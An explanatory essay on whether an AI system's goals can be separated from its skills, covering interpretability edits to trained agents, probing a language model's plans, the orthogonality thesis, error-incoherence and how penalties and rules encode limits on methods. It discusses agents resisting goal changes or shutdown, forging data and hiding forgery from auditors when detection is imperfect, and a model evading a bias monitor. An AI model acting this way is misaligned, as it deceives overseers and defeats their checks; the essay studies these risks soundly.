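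They then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 in which activity was high wherever the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly carry the cheese's location but also something else.

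Next, they raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, so that one channel responded as if there were cheese at a spot they chose. The mouse often went towards that spot, even when there was real cheese elsewhere. But sometimes it didn't, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and the edit worked less well for spots far from the usual path to the corner.

Mini and colleagues measured success as the average probability that the mouse would make the right move at each step of the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move is under 3 per cent. Putting real cheese at the target location worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

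These edits may not have changed the mouse's goal at all. The channels hold the location of the cheese, so changing them is more like moving the cheese than making the mouse want something else. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference from the network's activity. The mouse often behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the mouse seek the cheese more.

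A similar edit for the corner comes closer to changing a goal. It made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, although the reverse edit did not make it less likely to. When Mini and colleagues combined this edit with the one that subtracts the cheese, both still had their effects. So they could partly adjust the two attractions separately, while the mouse could still find its way through a maze. They describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

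*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports "some limited success" with a related edit to an agent that plays Minecraft.

### When the goal arrives as an input

Some agents are built to receive a new goal each time. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes agents that head for places whose internal representation resembles the goal's. When researchers gave one patch of the map a representation like the goal's, the agent often detoured through it, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room a representation opposite to the goal's, the agent found a route to the goal that avoided the room.

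In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) replaced the goal of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and tested it in simulation. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove and put it on a plate. They left the text unchanged but replaced the internal features of the word "stove" in the first layer with those of "wooden cabinet". The robot then moved the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs, as often as when the written instruction named the cabinet. Random features never had this effect in that scene. In the mirror-image scene, the same number of features worked in only 8 of 20 runs, but a larger set worked in all 20.

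Perales Valdes and Garg could redirect the robot by replacing the goal word's whole internal state, but only in early layers, up to layer 6 of the 18 (counting from 0) if the word gave a location and up to layer 2 if it named an object. When they also replaced the internal states for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, the edit worked up to layer 13. By the middle of the network, then, the goal has spread from the instruction into the model's representation of the scene.

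This is good evidence that a goal can change while the skill stays intact, but the goal here is the instruction given to the robot. Training had also tied some tasks to their scenes. In one group of tasks, the robot succeeded in 61 out of 100 episodes with no instruction. Perales Valdes and Garg left out such scenes because the robot ignores the instruction in them, so changing a word can't redirect it.

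### A language model's map and plans

A language model agent receives its goal in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids drawn in text. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open floors, compared with 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes.

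The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder, and none significantly affected the model's performance. An agent with a fixed habit of going right and then up would have failed this test.

The researchers also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress this association.

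Probes trained on the model's activity just before it began to reason were used to find out what it represented internally. The best probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, but it was poor on walls. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares on grids 11 squares wide. Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. Before reasoning, it got the next move right in 41.5 per cent of cases and the next five in 7.3 per cent, compared with 25 and 0.1 per cent for guessing. After reasoning, it got the next move right in 66.5 per cent of cases, but the map and the longer plans were harder to read.

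On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87 per cent were optimal on the real grid, so the map accounts for the moves less well than the grid does. The model's mistakes are more informative. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. In the densest mazes, only 37.4 per cent of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map.

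The researchers could read this information more easily than they could use it to control the model. Editing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map did not change the model's moves. Edits changed the moves only when the researchers made them in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed up on this with the same model and tried to separate its beliefs, its values and its choices. They took its beliefs about the state s from probes and inferred a value g for each state from its moves. The *belief-action gap* of a move a is

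R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where T(s, a) is the state that the move leads to, E averages over the decoded beliefs, and the maximum is over all possible moves a′. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move by its own beliefs and values. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded beliefs became *less* precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway.

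The values are the weak point of this analysis. With four moves to choose from, they predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, so it is doubtful that they capture the model's goal.

Okcu and colleagues had little success with editing either. Their targeted edits to the model's internal activity produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as random edits. Adding a sentence to the model's written reasoning that called its second choice correct worked much better. The model always switched if, at that point, it gave the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70 per cent, and it still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 95 per cent. Okcu and colleagues note that other internal edits might work better.

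### Is there anything to find?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that probing for goals assumes researchers can list the possible goals and match them to internal states. This assumption may fail because a single network may have several mechanisms for pursuing the same goal, or because part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might learn to look for something yellow in a grid where the only yellow thing is cheese. We could reasonably say it is after cheese, but nothing inside it represents cheese.

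Both objections apply to real agents. Mini and colleagues found 11 cheese channels and had evidence of further mechanisms. They also knew how the network had been trained, so they started with two possible goals, the cheese and the corner. In some mazes the mouse went to neither. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to find yellow lines. Someone who looked inside one of these agents might find only a detector for green, and would have to know about the training mazes to see what it was for.

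The argument is weaker against editing than against probing. If researchers can edit the network to send the mouse to a spot they chose, they have predicted something new about its behaviour, whether or not other networks represent cheese in the same way. The critics accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

How separately a goal is stored seems to depend mostly on how it got into the system. In a program with an explicit search, designers can replace the objective and keep the rest. In the robot model, researchers can replace an instruction in the early layers, before it mixes with everything else. The Sokoban and maze networks acquired their goals through training, and their goals are only partly separate from their skills. Researchers have changed the route, extended the skill and moved the target in these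 networks, but only by using attractions and plans that training had already produced. In the language model, researchers can read a rough map and a short plan, but they can't yet reliably change its moves by editing the map or the plan.

"It has the right goal but lacks the skill" may accurately describe how a trained network behaves, but in most networks the goal and the skill aren't separate components. Designers who are happy with such a network's goal can't assume it will stay the same while they train for more skill, because the training may change the weights that the goal depends on.

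## Does a system stay aligned as it becomes more capable?

As designers keep training a system to be more skilled, it may eventually become better at its task than they are. They can then no longer judge its methods one by one, because they could not have found those methods themselves. This is much of the case for judging a system by its goal.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, described the puzzle in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, using a chess game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky did not know what moves Kasparov would make. He could only guess at the best move in each position, and he would guess the same move whichever player's turn it was. But because he believed Kasparov was the better player, he could still predict that the game would end in one of the many positions that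 count as wins for Kasparov.

Yudkowsky's other example is a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the friend's next turn, but can be confident that they will reach the airport. Yudkowsky says the visitor has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The first is a goal and the other two are capabilities. The visitor doesn't need to know the route. But if the visitor is wrong about the goal and the friend is heading for the beach, the friend's skill will get them to the beach instead of the airport.

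In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) applied the same idea to an AI system that designs a more intelligent successor. The first system can't check what the successor would do in every scenario. If it could, it would know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter. This is the *Vingean principle*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. Reasoning about a smarter agent therefore has to be abstract. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through continuations, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

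Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search themselves, but people who train a neural network have to infer its goal from its behaviour or from what they can make out inside it. Even when they know the goal it was given, their predictions may be less useful than they sound. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary search whose task was to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Someone who knew the task could have predicted the regular signal, but would have been wrong to expect an oscillator to produce it.

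There is also a mathematical obstacle to trusting a smarter agent. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced further work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was their employer.) Such an agent would like to argue that its successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that for any statement φ,

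if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

So if T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T would prove every statement, including the false ones. Researchers have found partial workarounds. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but they considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

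### Does intelligence bring better goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a system's goals need not improve as it becomes more intelligent, so designers cannot rely on greater intelligence to fix them. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a superintelligent system could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

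Even a very intelligent agent might not discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom noted that David Hume thought beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning his life so that all his pain falls on Tuesdays.

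Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both claims are about what is possible, not how often training produces a bad goal. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare, so if most final goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody should be *extremely* confident before a system's release that it won't do so.

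Bostrom also gave a reason to expect a capable agent's goals to persist. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to prevent changes to them. It might still adopt a new goal in some cases, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. The argument applies to good and bad goals alike, but only to agents that understand their situation and can act to prevent changes to their goals. It therefore gives no reason to expect goals to persist earlier in training, when an algorithm is adjusting the weights of a system that doesn't know this is happening.

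A recent objection to orthogonality concerns the minds that evolution and training actually produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the fact that no agent can consider every course of action. A language model that chose each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Agents cope by ignoring nearly everything, and Heylighen argues that their values determine what they ignore. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, without first working out whether it is poisonous. On this view, knowledge and values evolved together in living things.

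According to Heylighen, language models also acquire the two together, because they learn from human writing. A plausible continuation of a text is usually one that readers would find both correct and acceptable. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, even if that would greatly increase production. An agent that judged everything by one rigid goal would be unable to choose among its options.

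This explains well why a model trained on text starts out with many human values, but it is less convincing as an argument that intelligence *needs* such values. AlphaZero faces the enormous number of possible chess games that Heylighen describes, and it learned which moves deserve attention from the results of its own games. If its programmers had rewarded losing, it would presumably have learned to notice ways to lose. Heylighen can reply that chess is a small, closed world and that such heuristics don't carry over to other problems. But the example shows that almost any goal can give an agent a way to filter its options. Developers also further train language models with reinforcement learning, and Heylighen agrees that the harder a system has to maximise one value, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes in the measure of that value.

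*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also doubts that language models will acquire drastically wrong goals. In one of the best-known examples of goal misgeneralisation, an agent collected keys and ignored chests, and any current model could explain why that would be a mistake. But understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. And GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up useless keys in its text grids, though it could surely have explained that a key is no use without a door. That is a minor fault, however, and the paper's main point is that no example of goal misgeneralisation it finds comes close to a wrong goal that could cause a catastrophe.

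### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

Engineers usually measure robustness as a single number, the amount by which a system's score falls in new situations. Mikulik's proposal to split it in two came out of work with several colleagues on systems that learn goals of their own. A simple formula shows why it matters to keep capability and alignment apart. Let c, from 0 to 1, be how effectively a system pursues its goal in a new situation, and let a, from −1 to 1, be how good that goal is for its designers. Suppose that the value of the result is

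V = c × a.

If a is 0.5, raising c from 0.2 to 0.8 raises V from 0.1 to 0.4. If a is −0.5, the same gain in skill lowers V from −0.1 to −0.4.

More robustness is therefore not always better. Mikulik suggested that we might sometimes prefer a system that becomes totally confused in a new situation to one that stays skilful but has the wrong goal, since the skilful one could, for example, hinder people who tried to shut it down. A commenter added that failures of skill might go away as systems grow while failures of alignment get worse.

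It isn't always clear whether a failure comes from a system's capability or its objective. Another commenter gave an image classifier's mistakes as an example of pure capability failure, since a classifier has no plans of its own. Someone else asked why its mistakes about pandas weren't failures of its objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

The formula also treats a as fixed while c rises, which may not be realistic. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, showed how the two can change together, using AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself. People usually judge a Go program only by how often it wins, but a program could clearly be trying to win and still lose to moderately good players. Another program could combine a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily with a powerful search for ways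 to reach the positions it rates highly. It would be very good at steering the game towards those positions, but not towards winning.

AlphaGo Zero had a little of this second fault whenever its network rated a bad position too highly, because its search then looked for ways to reach it. But the search also showed what was likely to happen next, and the program corrected the rating when its predictions turned out to be biased. Mennen therefore argued that search increased both capability and alignment. The next stage trained the policy network to imitate the results of the search, which should have reduced both because the imitation was imperfect. The program still improved overall, so search must have more than made up for these losses.

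In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a proposed way of training AI systems, amplification gives a system more computing power under a human overseer, and distillation trains a new system to imitate the result. Mennen thought that distillation would probably always lose some alignment, so the next round of amplification needs to be able to correct the loss.

The correction works in Go because the rules determine who has won, so a bad rating eventually leads to a wrong prediction. If nothing corrected the arbitrary value network, more search would only make the program better at reaching the wrong positions. A human overseer is a less reliable check than the rules of Go, especially when the system's work is too hard for the overseer to judge. Whether a system becomes better aligned as it becomes more capable therefore depends on what corrects its goal along the way.

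### Well-meant mistakes

Under Christiano's definition, an assistant who makes honest mistakes about what the operator wants is still aligned. This seems to imply that more capability can only help, by making such mistakes rarer. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked how to distinguish these mistakes from having a different goal. Suppose a machine uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what its user wants, but makes bad assumptions about human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong reward function. We could describe it as mistaken about the user's wishes, or as optimising something unrelated to them. Kosoy thought the choice depended on how we interpret the algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

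Whether a system stays aligned may depend partly on how it uses new evidence. Shah, who defended the definition, later compared it to *assistance games*, in which a machine is uncertain about a person's reward function and gathers information about it while helping. Such a machine can discover its mistakes. But a machine that assumes people's mistakes are random will become more confident with each game that the chess beginner wants to lose the queen, and a more capable machine may reach that conclusion sooner. Although its designers told it to serve the beginner, its assumption works in practice like a wrong goal because experience will not correct it.

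Kosoy also worried that a well-meaning system could mistakenly make sophisticated, catastrophic plans. For example, it might reason its way to the false belief that it is living in a simulation, and take some irreversible action because of it. Shah replied that if the system could predict that its user would object, it would be hard to call it intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that the system might not predict the objection, because it might expect the user in the supposed simulation to agree. Shah still thought this less likely to cause a disaster than a system with the wrong goal. Kosoy responded that an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is grave enough and takes long enough to solve.

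Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that the definition makes problems of competence look less urgent. Dai was thinking of systems that mean well but damage people's values. They might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up. They might invent entertainments more addictive than any that exist now. They might sincerely try to help with a moral question but produce an argument that is wrong and extremely persuasive. Good intentions alone do not remove these dangers, which increase as systems become more capable.

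Christiano agreed that alignment was not obviously a higher priority than these problems. Shah expected that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less optimistic about it protecting people from manipulation by other systems, because that takes great skill and the system would have no time to acquire it.

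Dai doubted that "irreversible" and "high-impact" mean much to a system that doesn't yet know what people value. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that every resource should go towards stopping humanity from settling other planets, and so see any other use of those resources as an irreversible loss. This seems a serious problem for Shah's reply, because a system can't be cautious without some idea of what could be lost. So a system whose intentions stay good may still cause harm as it becomes more capable.

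### Failures that point in no direction

All of this assumes that the system has some fairly stable aim, good or bad. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models' failures fit that picture. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and the variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. They called the variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors vary with no consistent bias.

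In the coding tasks, suppose that the model's code passes a certain test with probability p. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for that test is the variance divided by the error, which is p. It is 0 for a test that the model always fails and 0.5 for one that it passes half the time. Over many tests, a high error-incoherence means that the model's failures are mostly on tests that it sometimes passes.

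Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included coding, multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

In every setting, error-incoherence or a related measure of variation rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate. This does not show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly. Telling the models to reason for longer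 slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* likewise argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

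Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A sets the shape of the surface. Larger networks got closer to b, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. As network size increased, the networks improved more quickly at learning where to go than at continuing to head there over many steps.

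A more capable model might be less consistent because it has more ways to act. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* compared an infant, whose few possible actions are easy to see as serving its need for food and sleep, with an adult, whose many interests fit together less neatly. Hägele and colleagues also point out that small deviations build up over a long task unless corrected. When they averaged the answers from E attempts at the same question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. With a squared bias and a variance of 0.25 each, averaging 32 attempts would cut error-incoherence from 50 per cent to about 3. A model usually can't average repeated attempts when it is sending emails or deleting files.

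Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems' failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But the tasks they used had clear targets, and they believe the given goal matched the intended one. They divide bias into a gap between the intended goal and the given goal, and a gap between the given goal and the model's average behaviour. If the given goal is wrong, they expect the gap between it and the intended goal to dominate as models improve, because the model's other errors shrink while that gap remains. The CoastRunners boat would be an extreme case of this.

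Critics have questioned what the measure captures. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single number combines failures with different causes and remedies.

Two more agents in the five-by-five grid show that an unreliable agent and an agent with no fixed goal can have the same scores. The coin is at (2,4). The first agent always heads for the coin but breaks down on the way in half of the episodes. The second chooses at random, at the start of each episode, between the coin and the empty corner, and always gets there. Each agent collects the coin half the time, so each has an error of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 0.5. The first has the right goal and needs to become more reliable. The second is already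 skilled enough, but it has no fixed goal, and nobody can tell before an episode whether it will pursue the right one or the wrong one.

Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently in nearly every attempt, and it may have been like either agent. The distinction matters most for rare failures. If a system does what its designers want in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and skilfully pursues something harmful in the remaining one, its error-incoherence is 0.999. By this measure, the harmful episode is almost pure noise, even if every step in it served a single aim.

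## Can limits on methods be part of the goal?

A system can go wrong by pursuing the wrong goal, as the mouse does when it runs to a corner with no cheese. It can also achieve the intended result by a method its designers would never have allowed. Suppose an AI agent has to deliver a report to a client by Friday and can meet the deadline only by making up the data. Hardly anyone would want the forged report, but people may disagree about whether the agent that forges it has the wrong goal, or the right goal and a forbidden method. The answer depends on whether a goal can include limits on methods as well as a result to achieve.

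### End states and histories

A goal over *end states* ranks only final outcomes. If the goal is a report on the client's desk by Friday, a forged report meets it as well as an honest one. The designers could also require correct figures, but this would not fully rule out forgery, because a made-up figure can happen to be correct. Whether a figure is forged depends on where it came from, so a goal that excludes forgery has to take the past into account.

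A goal over *histories* does this by ranking whole sequences of events. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, used goals of this kind to examine the idea that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. They write a history as

o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …,

where each o is something the agent observes and each a is an action it takes. A goal is then a preference between histories or, when chance plays a part, between lotteries over histories. Two histories that end in the same place can contain different actions, so a goal can rank one above the other.

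Bowling and colleagues also cover *objective goals*, the goals a designer has for an agent. These goals rank histories of what the designer observes, which may include the agent's actions. A designer who can see the agent forging data can rank every history with forgery below every history without it, making a ban on forgery part of the goal.

If goals can range over histories, the view that only goals matter becomes nearly true by definition. Designers who dislike a method can ban it in the goal, and an agent that uses it then fails to meet that goal. No case could count against the view, so it is no longer very informative. A goal could even specify one exact sequence of moves, like the reward function R_A, which gave agent A a point for each move it made. If we described every agent by such a goal, B and C would no longer share a goal, because they take different routes to the coin.

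Most real goals are less extreme. Designers don't care which of the 70 shortest routes an agent takes to the corner, and AlphaGo's designers didn't object to Move 37. But a client does care about forgery. Agents that use different methods can share a goal if it ranks those methods equally.

An objective goal ranks only what the designer observes. If a forgery leaves no trace that the designer can see, the goal ranks the forged history and the honest one equally. But the client wants real data whether or not anyone checks. Objective goals therefore model the given goal better than they model the intended one, and the difference matters as soon as the designer turns the ban into a penalty.

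### What a penalty does

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for delivering a report on time, nothing for delivering it late, and a 100-point penalty for forging the data. If the penalty applies every time, forging the data to meet the deadline brings 10 − 100 = −90 points. In practice, the penalty applies only if somebody notices the forgery. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5 points. Forging then brings 10 − 5 = 5 points on average, which is more than an honest agent gets for a late report. If a point's worth of effort spent hiding the forgery cut the chance of getting caught to 1 per cent, the average would rise to 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 points.

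| What the agent does | Points if forgery always costs 100 | Average points if it costs 100 only when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and is late | 0 | 0 |
| Forges the data | −90 | 5 |
| Forges the data and hides it | −91 | 8 |

The designers can raise the penalty. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, forging loses points on average once the penalty is more than 200 points. But if the agent can hide its forgery as in the table, the penalty must be more than 900, and a more skilful agent may be able to hide it even better. The penalty must also rise with the value of a report. If one report is worth 150 points, a penalty of 100 will not prevent forgery even when detection is certain.

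A penalty in the goal an agent is given is different from a limit the agent respects. Imagine two agents trained in an office where an auditor checks every figure. One has learned not to forge figures, and the other has learned not to get caught forging them. Both goals call for the same behaviour in training, so neither agent forges anything and their scores are identical. If they move to an office where the auditor checks one report in twenty, the agent that only avoids getting caught will start to forge.

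If the auditor misses some forgeries during training, an agent that hides its forgeries earns more reward. This may have happened with the model that assessed loan applications, which learned to express its bias in words the monitor did not catch.

### Limits that a reward cannot express

A finite penalty also means that meeting a deadline can justify some risk of forgery. If punctuality is worth 10, lateness 0, and the penalty for forgery is 100, an honest report that is certain to be late is worth exactly as much as a punctual one with a 10 per cent chance of being forged, since 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. Someone who thinks that no deadline justifies any risk of forgery would reject every such trade-off.

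Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences a reward can represent, and an absolute ban on forgery fails one of their conditions, called *continuity*. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be an honest report on time, B an honest report that is late, and C a forged report. For someone who rejects forgery absolutely, any lottery with a chance of C is worse than B, however small the chance. A lottery with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. No lottery is exactly as good as B, so no reward function can express the ban, however large its penalty for forgery.

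A limit that tolerates a little risk can fail in another way. Suppose the rule limits the chance of forgery to 1 per cent, and the agent could buy data from a supplier who forges them 2 per cent of the time. The rule forbids buying the data, so doing nothing is better. But the agent could also toss a coin and buy the data only if it lands heads. The chance of forgery is then 1 per cent, which the rule allows, and this plan is better than doing nothing because it may produce a report on time. This violates the condition of *independence*, which requires that if doing nothing is better than buying, it is also better than a coin toss between the two. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for problems in which an agent must maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some minimum.

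Other limits depend on earlier steps as well as the latest one. If an agent has a travel budget of $4,000, it may book a $400 hotel room when it has spent $3,000 but not when it has spent $3,800. A reward that depends only on the current purchase can't distinguish these cases. Bowling and colleagues have a further condition that rules out such reversals. Under this condition, adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse which one is preferred. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the reward function a running total of spending.

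Bowling and colleagues conclude that problems with constraints don't always fit their notion of a goal. That notion may also be too narrow, since it is reasonable to refuse to take any risk of forgery. Either way, designers can want a limit that they can't express as a reward.

### Ranking the rule above the task

A designer who wants an absolute ban can give up continuity, an approach that Bowling and colleagues trace to work by Hausner in 1953. Each history then gets several scores instead of one. The agent could compare two histories by forgery first and consider the deadline only if they tie. The report could then be worth 10 points or 10 million without affecting the ban, so the designers don't have to guess how large a penalty to set. The agent also gains nothing by hiding a forgery, because it counts whether or not anyone notices.

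This works well in examples where the agent knows what each action will lead to, but real agents rarely do. An agent that copies figures from a colleague's spreadsheet can't be certain that the colleague didn't invent them. If any chance of forgery outweighs the value of completing the task, the agent will never use the spreadsheet, and it may never write a report.

Rules for people avoid this by covering only what someone knowingly does. But an agent under such a rule could comply by not asking where its figures came from. A rule's wording also creates gaps. An agent ordered never to forge data could leave out the measurements that undermine its conclusion, or get another agent to supply the numbers. Each gap needs another rule, and two rules of equal rank may conflict, for instance if one forbids deceiving a client and another forbids revealing a colleague's private information.

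### Following the operator's evident intent

Designers can't list every unwanted method, but they can tell a system to do what its operator evidently means. A client who orders a market report obviously wants real data, with the inconvenient measurements left in, even if the order doesn't say so. An agent that understood its designers' intentions would not have flipped the Lego block or circled the CoastRunners lagoon.

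Christiano's definition of intent alignment implicitly includes limits on methods. If H would object to forgery, then not forging is part of what H wants. An agent that knows this and forges the data anyway is not trying to do what H wants, even if it sincerely wants H to have the report on time. The definition excuses a forbidden method only if the agent honestly believes H would accept it.

But an agent can misread the client's intent, and might wrongly conclude that the client cares more about the deadline than about the data. The client may also want forged data, and a faithful agent would then provide them unless some rule ranked above the client's wishes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, where the model should put the safety boundary first.

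It is also unclear whether this approach will keep working as systems become more capable. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that models have to follow the spirit of their rules, but worries about where this leads when a very capable system comes under enough logical pressure. The essay cites Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots start with a law against harming humans and reason their way to a higher duty to humanity as a whole. Mowshowitz grants that language models are good at working out what people mean, and that this helps. But a system that can recognize when a rule is badly worded could use the same ability to justify breaking a good rule.

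### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic ask of their models

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when a method is acceptable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines ranked rules with evident intent. The top rules, called "root" rules, cannot be overridden by anyone who uses the models. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and defaults that the context can override. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

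Within this ranking, OpenAI asks its models to respect the "letter and spirit" of instructions. Models should consider what a user evidently wants, but must not pursue aims that the instructions don't state or logically imply. For example, a model can advise a user who is having trouble with a colleague, but must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

For longer tasks, the model and the user agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it has to stop and ask. The scope for booking a business trip to London might include a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. The model has to stay within the scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and OpenAI writes that "no exceptions apply". If the model can't finish the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider one.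 In our example, the agent would tell the client that the report will be late.

OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of its new approach, alongside firm safety boundaries. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

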